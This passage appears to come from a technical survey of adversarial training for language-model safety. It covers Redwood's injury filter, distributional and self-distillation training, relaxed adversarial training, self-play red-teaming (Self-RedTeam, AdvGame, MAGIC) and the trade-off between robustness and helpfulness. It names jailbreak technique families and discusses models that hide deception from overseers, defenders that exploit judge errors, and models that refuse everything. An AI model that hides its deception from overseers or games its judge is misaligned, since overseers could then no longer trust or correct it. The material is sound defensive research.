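After 228,000 failed attacks, another 228,000 of the same kind would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

### Redwood's story filter

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research used this loop to try to eliminate one kind of failure almost completely. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. Any injury the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

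The first classifier learned from 166,210 story extracts labelled by contractors. The team then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each:

- Contractors wrote extracts by hand that described an injury but scored below 5 per cent. This added 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' extracts, and the team kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples, although only about a fifth of them still described an injury.
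- Contractors rewrote extracts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The team looked for the strictest threshold that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, so a 50 per cent preference for the filtered sentences would mean no loss of quality. With the final classifier, the team chose to discard any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above 0.18 per cent. The filter rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, but raters preferred the filtered version 49.4 per cent of the time.

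Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to this threshold, and they leave open whether other tasks would allow one so strict. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding half of them does little harm, but a customer who asks the shop's assistant where a parcel is needs one particular answer, which a strict threshold might discard.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary inputs. The team tested the classifiers on 100,033 randomly drawn extracts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The classifier trained without attacks missed two of these, and so did the final one. The filter had already cut the rate of injuries from 2.4 per cent to about 0.002 per cent before any adversarial training.

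Attacks did become slower. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The full paper by Ziegler and colleagues gives the increase without the tool as a factor of 2.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5), although the conference abstract describes it as a tripling.

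The attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. Training therefore seems to have removed some old failures without creating many new ones.

### Measuring an improvement when failures are already rare

Two misses in about 100,000 extracts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per 100,000. Adversarial training could have halved or doubled the rate of ordinary failures, and the test would probably have missed the change. The team would have needed about 2.3 million labelled extracts for each classifier to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per 100,000. Redwood's researchers estimated that labelling 30,000 extracts, enough to find about one failure, would cost $10,000. At that price, the larger test would have cost more than $700,000 per classifier.

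Finding a failure with the tool cost about $8, so the team relied on the time an attack takes. But that time depends on the attackers' habits as well as on the classifier. If contractors know only a few tricks and training blocks those, the time goes up even if most of the classifier's failures remain.

Redwood's researchers later concluded that something like this had happened. They said their first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, but random sampling still turned up failures. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and wrote an extract in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave the extract a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough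 to pass the filter.

The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so most of the examples were borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died the day before. This gave the classifier little chance to learn from blatant injuries it had wrongly accepted. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks.

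The classifier had not even learned the attacks well. With an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent instead of the strict threshold, it classed more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training as harmless, although most described injuries. The researchers suspected that much of the measured gain arose because the classifier recognised the style of the contractors' examples and scored anything in that style more cautiously. If so, it would not apply the same caution to an attacker who wrote differently.

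The researchers did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since a larger model and better choices might have changed the result. The project does show that doubling the time an attack takes is weak evidence of robustness when the same people make the same kind of attack before and after training.

### Sampling requests that nobody has collected

Contractors write attacks slowly, and a program that searches for them has to test many wordings. Researchers therefore began to attack the numbers inside the model, since following a gradient through these numbers is far faster than searching through text. *Latent adversarial training*, which dates from 2024, alters a model's internal activations until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the alteration. A related method alters the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each word when it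 enters the model.

Both methods start from a fixed list of harmful requests and search only near them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this misses many simple failures. A model may withstand an elaborate attack but answer the same request when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into another language.

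They distinguish the *population robust risk*, which is the average worst-case loss over all the harmful requests that people might naturally write, from the *empirical robust risk*, which is the same average over the training list:

Population robust risk = E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y) ], for (x, y) drawn from q

Empirical robust risk = the average of max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y), for (x, y) in the training list

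Here y is a harmful answer, x is a request that leads to it, δ is a change to the embeddings of x, and q is the natural distribution of pairs (x, y). A better search for δ improves the maximum for each request on the list but does not help with requests missing from it.

Hu and colleagues sampled missing requests with a *diffusion language model*, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily work back from an answer to a request. The researchers gave the diffusion model the opening of a harmful answer with a blank space before it, and the model filled the space with requests that could plausibly have come first.

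Their method, *distributional adversarial training*, generates 1,000 requests in this way for each of 100 harmful behaviours. It sends them to the model it is meant to protect and keeps the 16 per behaviour that draw the most harmful answers. During training, it changes the embeddings of these 1,600 requests over 20 or 40 gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely. It then adjusts the model to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A further loss term penalises departures from the original model's answers in ordinary conversations.

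Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model in place of the natural distribution. Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. Let ε be the average distance between the real distribution of requests for a given harmful answer and the diffusion model's distribution, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of requests. Then

| population risk − risk under the diffusion model | ≤ 2Mε

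If M is 1 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. The bound is useful only if ε is small, and the proof does not show that it is. Keeping only the 16 most effective requests also makes the training distribution differ from the one in the theorem. Finally, the bound applies to an average over natural requests, not to the worst one.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage of behaviours on which each attack succeeded at least once. The last column counts a behaviour if any of the five attacks succeeded on it.

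| Training | Gradient search | Attacker model that rewrites requests | Random changes to the text | Plain request, 1,000 times | Diffusion model's requests | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding changes only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT, which mixes text attacks and embedding changes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
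| Diffusion requests only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

Distributional training has by far the lowest combined rate, but its advantage comes from the diffusion model's requests, which are the kind it trained on. Against the other four attacks, which it had not trained on, it does no better than earlier methods. The separate rates imply that those four attacks together broke between 8 and 18 per cent of behaviours after distributional training, and between 4 and 10 per cent after MixAT. MixAT had some advantage here because it had trained on gradient searches. The experiment shows that training on one generator's requests protects a model against new requests from the same generator, including requests about new behaviours. It gives little evidence of extra protection against other attacks.

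The results support using both parts of the method. Random changes to the text succeeded on 88 per cent of behaviours against the model trained on the diffusion requests without embedding changes. The diffusion requests succeeded just as often against the model trained on embedding changes alone.

The number and effectiveness of the requests mattered too. When the researchers trained on 16 generated requests per behaviour instead of one, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54 to 22 per cent. When they used the 16 least effective requests out of each 1,000, the attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time, more often than after training on a single effective request.

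### Teaching a model to turn back

A model that has memorized a refusal may have learned only how to begin an answer. Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B by their method. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 of its answers to plain harmful requests, and 99.66 per cent were identical. They then supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. After about eight words, it almost never refused directly. It rarely gave harmful help, and usually stopped short or repeated itself endlessly instead.

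The researchers therefore separate *safe entry* (starting with a refusal) from *recovery* (refusing after an unsafe answer has begun). Let r(w) be the probability that the model eventually refuses once its answer starts with the words w. Training on a fixed refusal pushes r(w) close to 1 when w is empty, but the training loss does not depend on what the model does after a compliant opening. Two models could have the same loss even if one always recovered from such an opening and the other never did.

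*Adversarial self-distillation* trains a model on the unsafe answers that it writes itself. It uses two copies of the same model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays fixed for the round:

1. The student receives an attacked request and writes an answer. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the method uses it for training.
2. The teacher receives the original request without the attack, which it would normally refuse. For the Llama model, the researchers also told the teacher that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.
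3. At every word of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word, as if it had written the answer so far.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If p(v) is the student's probability for the next word v and q(v) is the teacher's, training lowers the *reverse KL divergence*

Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) ), summed over all words v

Suppose the student has begun an unsafe answer and gives a 90 per cent probability to a next word that continues it and 10 per cent to one that breaks it off, while the teacher gives 20 and 80 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student's probabilities to 30 and 70 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.03. The student learns in this way to break off an unsafe answer it has already begun.

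A second term applies the same measure to ordinary requests, where both copies see the same text, to stop the student from drifting from its earlier behaviour. The two terms have equal weight, so the objective resembles the combined objective with λ = 1, except that the second term measures change from the starting model rather than how well the model serves its users. Without that term, a Llama model refused all the harmless test questions after one round.

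Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that the student's chance of recovering from an opening w differs from the teacher's by at most √(K/2), where K is the expected sum of these divergences over the rest of the answer. If K is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90 per cent of the time, the student recovers at least 80 per cent of the time. The bound is uninformative if K is 2 or more, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. It also isn't useful if the teacher seldom recovers. The training loss averages over words and simplifies the probabilities, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a low K.

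Each round began with about 228,000 new attacks on the current model. On Qwen, 32,894 succeeded before the first round and 11 before the fifth. The researchers then tested the models on 100 behaviours kept out of training, and ran the same attacks on versions that other teams released. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Training | Attacker model that rewrites requests | Diffusion model's requests | Any of five attacks |
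|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distributional | 35 | 11 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-distillation | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distributional, then self-distillation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | No adversarial training | 70 | 99 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent | 56 | 92 | 96 |
| Llama-3-8B | Distributional | 38 | 15 | 47 |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 8 |

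Hu and colleagues, who developed distributional training, measured a combined rate of 18 per cent on Qwen, whereas Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured 44 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the attacker model, which never succeeded in the original test but succeeded on 35 per cent of behaviours in the new one. Both teams used the same published attack, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues' implementation was much stronger, so the original test had understated the model's exploitability.

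The comparison also favours self-distillation because its training included nearly every kind of attack in the test, although those training attacks targeted other behaviours. Distributional training did not use an attacker model, and the attack that uses one accounts for most of the gap between the two methods. Neither table shows how a self-distilled model would perform against a kind of attack absent from its training.

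The 8 per cent figure for Llama is probably also too low. The researchers ran ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest combined rate. By the tenth, the rate had risen to 16 per cent, even though before each of the last three rounds at most two of the roughly 228,000 training attacks had succeeded. The near absence of successful training attacks was therefore weak evidence that the model would resist new requests.

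Recovery may not explain the whole improvement either. On Qwen, self-distillation kept a substantial share of direct refusals after a compliant opening, as its designers intended. On Llama, after an eight-word compliant opening, the self-distilled model refused directly 6 per cent of the time and the distributionally trained one 16 per cent. Both gave harmful answers 9 per cent of the time. Yet the self-distilled Llama model was much harder to attack in the main test, so it must have gained most of its resistance in some other way, perhaps by being more likely to refuse from the start. Each result comes from a single training run.

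### Describing an input that nobody can produce

All these methods need a failing input, or at least a starting point near one, and a developer cannot always produce either. Hubinger gives the example of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but anyone given them could check them by multiplying. A model that misbehaved only after seeing those primes would pass every round of adversarial training.

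*Relaxed adversarial training* develops Christiano's suggestion that the adversary describe such inputs instead of producing them. Here the description might be "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities, and training penalises the model by their product:

Penalty = P(an input in real use fits the description) × P(the model misbehaves, given that the input fits)

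If the overseer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the factors will turn up and a 90 per cent chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is the product of the two, 0.0009. This is the probability of an input that both fits the description and causes a failure, so with accurate estimates it can't exceed the model's total probability of failure. A far-fetched description adds little to the penalty because an input is unlikely to fit it.

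The adversary could describe the class as "inputs on which the model misbehaves". The penalty would then equal the total probability of failure, but the description would not help the overseer estimate that probability. The hard part becomes judging what the model would do with an input, rather than finding the input.

The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to work out the answer from the model's internals. Hubinger would give this task to an amplified version of the model, with people taking part at least in the early stages. This overseer would need more information about the model's workings than the model has. For instance, it might find the part that represents the model's goal and check that part separately from the model's knowledge of the world. To make this possible, Hubinger suggests better tools for inspecting trained models, training that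 rewards a model for being easy to inspect, or designs that keep the parts separate from the start. A reader of the proposal doubted that capable models would divide into such parts.

The method works only if developers can find a model that is capable, safe and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is safe. Without that transparency, an overseer can still reject dangerous models out of suspicion, but would reject safe ones for the same reason. Hubinger considers finding such a model the most demanding condition, and says the approach has little chance of working without this level of transparency.

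The main objection is that training against the overseer's judgement could make that judgement unreliable. The penalty might improve a model that would otherwise turn out badly, or it might teach the model to look good to the overseer, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agrees that this is one of the chief concerns, but he answers that the overseer's judgement has to be reliable only until a model starts to deceive, so the developer faces ordinary overfitting rather than an opponent. He hopes to use the penalty to enforce some property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as the model caring only about the immediate results of its actions. This answer depends on the overseer noticing the first signs of deception. A low penalty can't confirm that the overseer is noticing them, because a model that had learned to hide those signs would also receive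 a low penalty.

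## Training experiments: an attacker trained alongside the model

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it. New attacks can also stop working if the methods that generate them never change, as happened in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments.

Attacks that nearly always fail also give the model little to learn from. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request and learns from how their rewards differ. If it writes four answers and each has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, the four include both harmful and safe answers 87.5 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, this happens only about 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise all four rewards are the same, and the model learns nothing from the request.

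*Self-play* replaces the fixed set of attacks with an attacker that trains at the same time as the defender. Once the defender resists an attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. OpenAI trains GPT-Red this way at production scale, and three published studies have tried it on small open models.

### Why the two sides can go round in circles

Suppose an attacker has two techniques, role-play and translation, and the defender can guard against only one at a time.

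| | Defender guards against role-play | Defender guards against translation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses role-play | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Attacker uses translation | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

The two sides take turns, and each makes its best response to the other's latest choice. The attacker starts with role-play, so the defender guards against role-play. The attacker switches to translation, and the defender guards against that instead. The attacker then goes back to role-play, and the cycle repeats forever. A laboratory that measured the attack success rate after each of the defender's moves would get zero every time and might think it had solved the problem.

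The defender does better by choosing its guard at random. If it guards against role-play with probability q and against translation otherwise, role-play succeeds with probability 1 − q and translation with probability q. The attacker will use whichever technique is more likely to succeed, so the defender's best choice is q = 1/2, which holds both to a 50 per cent success rate. If the attacker also splits its attacks evenly, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*. A defender that always uses the same guard loses every time to the attacker's best response. The attacker's success rate is then 1/2 higher than at equilibrium, so the defender's exploitability, in the game-theoretic sense, is 1/2.

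The cycle occurs because each side responds only to its opponent's latest move. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to its opponent's whole record. If the attacker has used role-play 60 times and translation 40 times, the defender guards against role-play even if the last attack used translation. Translation then works better, so the attacker uses it more and its record moves back towards an even split. Both sides keep switching, but in any finite zero-sum game the long-run shares of their choices converge to an equilibrium.

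Keeping past attackers, or a population of different ones, in training penalises the defender as soon as it loses its resistance to an old technique, before the current attacker has rediscovered it. But the convergence result applies to the mixture of all the defender's past choices. The latest defender may still guard against only one technique, so releasing that version alone would lose the benefit.

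A language model can often learn to resist both techniques at once, so cycling isn't inevitable. It becomes a risk when learning to resist one attack weakens resistance to another, as happened in early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 with instructions in pasted text.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, first released in June 2025, describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round works as follows:

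1. The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request, or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The defender earns a reward for a safe answer, and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts for the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.
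5. The model learns from both roles.

Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refuses everything will lose many rounds. The attacker gets extra reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Both the attacker and the defender reason privately before they write, and both get a small reward for using the right format.

The researchers also trained the model to imitate its original answers to 30,000 ordinary requests. Without this step, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate against GPT-4o on an instruction-following test fell from 37 to 21 per cent. With it, the win rate was 38 per cent, but the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from 27 to 37 per cent.

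Training against a changing defender kept the attacks more varied. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. Attacks were least varied without private reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version without private reasoning answered only 53 per cent of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 94 per cent for the full method.

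Self-RedTeam made all five models in the study more robust. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, jailbreaks of the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 74 per cent of the time before training and 37 per cent after. They succeeded 50 per cent of the time against a defender trained on a fixed set of requests. On a set of older jailbreaks from the web, however, the success rates after the two kinds of training were about the same, at 11 and 10 per cent.

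The fixed set appears to have contained only plain requests, with no jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewrites from an attacker that didn't keep learning would have worked as well.

### Two models with different aims

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first released in December 2025 by researchers at Meta and the University of Tübingen, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. The researchers argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, updates both models at every training step.

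AdvGame also avoids a zero-sum reward. The defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and *deflect* harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

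For each starting request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge model picks the better of each pair, and training makes the preferred text more likely. A version that changes the meaning of the original request automatically loses to one that preserves it, so the attacker can't replace every request with the same attack. A penalty keeps both models close to their starting points, which helps keep the attacks readable.

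AdvGame generates attacks and answers with a moving average of each model's weights, so neither model trains only against the other's latest version. This serves a similar purpose to keeping a mixture of past opponents, which AdvGame doesn't store, though the two methods are not the same. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time after training with the average and 49.5 per cent without it.

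The researchers also trained a model with an attacker that learned the required format but never got better at attacking. Jailbreaks succeeded against this model 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for the original model. Training with an attacker that did get better halved the remaining failures, but most of the reduction was achieved with the fixed attacker.

AdvGame also held up well against attack programs it had not trained with. An attacker model that repeatedly rewrites requests succeeded on 45 per cent of harmful goals against the original Qwen model, 37 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 7 per cent against AdvGame. A gradient search, which can produce unreadable text, succeeded on 62, 23 and 25 per cent respectively.

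The Llama version answered 99 per cent of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks before training, but only 70 per cent after. The researchers think its attacker was too weak to produce enough such requests for the defender to train on.

### An attacker that goes first

*MAGIC*, released in February 2026 by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two Chinese universities, treats the contest as a sequential game in which the defender receives the attack before responding. It also uses two models, but trains them in alternating turns of 15 steps, holding one fixed while the other trains.

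An ordinary Llama model often refuses to write attacks, so the researchers first trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. During self-play, the attacker began to combine strategies it had learned separately. The defender trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with rewards much like Self-RedTeam's.

Unlike the other two methods, MAGIC does not penalise the attacker for changing a request's meaning, at least in its published reward formula. Whether a refusal counts as correct also depends on the original request, not the rewritten one. An attacker can therefore gain by rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one, because the defender loses points for answering it.

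The table gives each study's results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak. Each study used a different judge, so only figures from the same judge are comparable.

| Judge | Training | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | None | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| WildGuard | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | None | 69.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% |
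| GPT-4o | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Attacks spread over several messages remained effective. In separate tests on the same Qwen model, Self-RedTeam lowered their success rate from 88 to 80 per cent and MAGIC from 95 to 85 per cent.

MAGIC also tested a frozen attacker, but its results differed from AdvGame's. Jailbreaks succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time against the defender trained with a frozen attacker, compared with 19.8 per cent for the full method. But that defender answered only 81 per cent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5 per cent for the full method. In this experiment, the learning attacker made the defender more useful but easier to jailbreak. The results may differ because MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned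 20 strategies, while AdvGame's had learned only a format.

A defender can also become specialised against the attacker it trains with. MAGIC's trained attacker was much better than an untrained one against four other models. Against Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it succeeded 58 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the untrained attacker. Against MAGIC's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9 per cent of the time and the untrained one 10.5 per cent.

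### What the equilibrium theorems prove

The Self-RedTeam paper includes a theorem about what holds if such training reaches a Nash equilibrium. The defender's reward for giving response y to prompt x is r(x, y), which is −1 for an unsafe response, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal. The attacker's reward is −r(x, y). The theorem states that at equilibrium, no prompt gives the defender a negative expected reward.

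The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose some prompt gives the defender a negative expected reward.
2. The attacker could send only that prompt, which would make the defender's average reward negative.
3. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing at least that well, so the defender's average reward must already be negative.
4. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0, so it could gain by changing its strategy. The two sides were therefore not at equilibrium.

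In the game with two techniques, half the attacks still succeed at equilibrium because the defender has no reply that is safe against both. The theorem's better result depends on the assumption that a safe reply is always available.

A non-negative expected reward still allows unsafe responses. If the defender answers a prompt unsafely 40 per cent of the time and perfectly the other 60 per cent, its expected reward is −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. The unsafe answers can persist at a Nash equilibrium if the attacker never sends that prompt, since the defender then gains nothing by improving its answer.

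*MAGIC* proves a stronger claim by using a stricter equilibrium, called *subgame perfect*, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender therefore gives only responses with the highest reward, because sometimes giving a worse one would lower its average. Since a safe refusal earns at least 0, all of these responses earn at least 0 and are safe.

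This proof relies mostly on the stricter definition, which assumes that the defender already responds optimally to every prompt. The proof does not depend on what the attacker does, but training still requires an attacker to find the prompts to which the defender responds suboptimally.

### Whether the premises hold

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and the measured failures suggest that it didn't. MAGIC's claim covers every response to every prompt, so a single unsafe answer would disprove it for the trained model. MAGIC's own judge rated the Qwen model's answers unsafe for 19.8 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks. The researchers report that the contest between attacker and defender gradually stabilised. But an attacker can also stop improving because it no longer finds successes to learn from, as seems to have happened in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment.

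Self-RedTeam's proof also needs an attacker that can send any prompt. The attacker it actually trains can only rewrite requests from a list, and the model's tendencies limit what it writes. At best, the theorem would cover only the prompts that such an attacker can produce, which can leave out effective attacks. AdvGame's own attacker, with ten tries per goal, succeeded against the Qwen defender on 11 per cent of harmful goals, while the gradient search succeeded on 25 per cent. AdvGame was deliberately designed to train only against readable attacks.

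In both theorems, "safe" means that the judge's reward is at least 0, so the results apply to actual safety only if the judge is right about every response. Self-play rewards both players for the judge's errors. The attacker gains when the judge mistakes a safe answer for a harmful one, and the defender gains when the judge overlooks harm.

Two judges of MAGIC's Qwen model disagreed much more after training than before. On 320 plain harmful requests, the original model's failure rate was about 25 per cent according to both GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard. After training with Qwen3Guard's rewards, the rate was 1.9 per cent according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4 per cent according to GPT-4o. Learning to satisfy one judge can't fully explain this gap, because Self-RedTeam's model trained with a different judge and showed a similar one (4.7 and 19.4 per cent). Both judges still rated the models as safer after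 training, but the theorems assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

Extra rewards also change the game. Self-RedTeam's attacker loses points if it changes a request's meaning or uses the wrong format, so it may avoid attacks that would have worked. The game with these penalties could then have an equilibrium at which some prompts still produce unsafe answers.

*Chasing Moving Targets* answers that the extra rewards constrain what each side may do, and that the theorem holds within those constraints. However, the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests. Letting the defender refuse only the harmful prompt in question could repair the proof. But the defender would then have to recognise that prompt and change its response to it without changing its other responses, which is hard to guarantee in a neural network.

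This objection doesn't affect MAGIC's theorem, because the only extra reward goes to the attacker. AdvGame is not a zero-sum game, so Self-RedTeam's proof doesn't apply to it. The AdvGame researchers show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each model can choose its output for every input separately. Even there, the penalty for moving away from the starting model leaves unsafe answers with some probability:

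probability of answer y ∝ (starting probability of y) × exp(reward of y / β)

AdvGame sets β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.1. Suppose the starting model gives an unsafe answer 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 higher for the safe answer. At equilibrium, the odds of a safe answer are (0.1/0.9) × e¹⁰, or about 2,400 to 1. An attacker who could try thousands of times would probably still get an unsafe answer.

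The theorems therefore don't support a claim of safety on any prompt for a trained model that nobody has shown to be at equilibrium. They do show that the idealised training goal is sound, because under their assumptions a defender at equilibrium has an expected reward of at least zero on every prompt.

A model close to equilibrium would have a weaker guarantee. If neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy, the defender's average reward must be at least −ε, because refusing everything would earn 0. The attacker could lower that average by at most another ε by always sending the same prompt, so the defender's expected reward on every prompt is at least −2ε. To find ε, a laboratory would have to know how much the best possible attacker could gain, which is the exploitability it set out to measure.

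## Trade-off studies: what robustness costs in helpfulness

If refusals never count as harm, a controller that refuses every request has no exploitability, but it is useless. Self-play methods avoid this outcome by rewarding the defender for answering harmless requests. The size of that reward determines how much usefulness the developer gives up for robustness, whether or not the developer chose it with that trade-off in mind.

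### Three ways to rule out a controller that refuses everything

Let R(m) be the controller's average loss on ordinary requests and ex(m) its exploitability under a fixed threat model and attack budget. A developer can look for the controller that

- makes R(m) + λ × ex(m) as small as possible (a penalty);
- makes R(m) as small as possible while ex(m) stays at or below c (a limit on exploitability);
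- makes ex(m) as small as possible while R(m) stays within h of the loss without any defence (a limit on lost helpfulness).

Suppose the shop can choose between four versions of its assistant. Versions A and B have the same figures as in the earlier example of the combined objective.

| Version | Ordinary loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 2% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |

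With a penalty, the shop chooses A if λ is below 1/16, B if it is between 1/16 and 1, C if it is between 1 and 45, and the assistant that refuses everything if it is above 45. With a limit of 10 per cent on exploitability, the shop chooses B. With a limit of 1 per cent, only the assistant that refuses everything qualifies, so the shop has nothing fit to release. If the shop accepts at most 3 points more ordinary loss than A has, it chooses B again, and the assistant that refuses everything does not qualify.

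The penalty weight corresponds to the rate at which tightening the limit raises ordinary loss. Suppose training can produce a range of assistants, and the lowest ordinary loss possible at exploitability e is 0.02 + 0.001/e. A limit of 10 per cent then gives an ordinary loss of 3 per cent. Tightening that limit slightly raises the loss by 0.001/e², or 0.1, for each unit of exploitability removed, so a penalty with λ = 0.1 leads to the same assistant. The rate rises to 0.4 at a limit of 5 per cent and to 10 at a limit of 1 per cent, where removing another tenth of a percentage point of exploitability adds about one percentage point of ordinary loss.

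The shop can also end up choosing a version under a limit on exploitability that it would not choose under any penalty. Suppose it had a fifth assistant with an ordinary loss of 8 per cent and an exploitability of 5 per cent. It would choose this assistant under a limit of 6 per cent, but for every λ, either B or C has a lower total than the fifth assistant.

If the laboratory underestimates exploitability, it gives it too little weight in training. Suppose its red team finds only half of what the best attacker could do, and the limit is 5 per cent. Training stops when measured exploitability reaches 5 per cent, but true exploitability is still 10 per cent. The weight settles at 0.2 per unit of measured exploitability, which is equivalent to 0.1 per unit of true exploitability, whereas meeting the limit would have taken 0.4. Underestimation causes a similar error when a developer fixes λ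 in advance, because halving measured exploitability has the same effect as halving λ.

### Separate scores for help and harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with a limit on harm. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If one answer explains a crime in detail and the other refuses, people have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single choice. Dai and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the first ranking and a *cost model* on the second, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and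 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers first wrote the aim as the highest average reward for which no answer has a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then adjusts λ as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the rule. If G is the amount by which the estimated average cost exceeds its limit, then *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) sets

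ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × G

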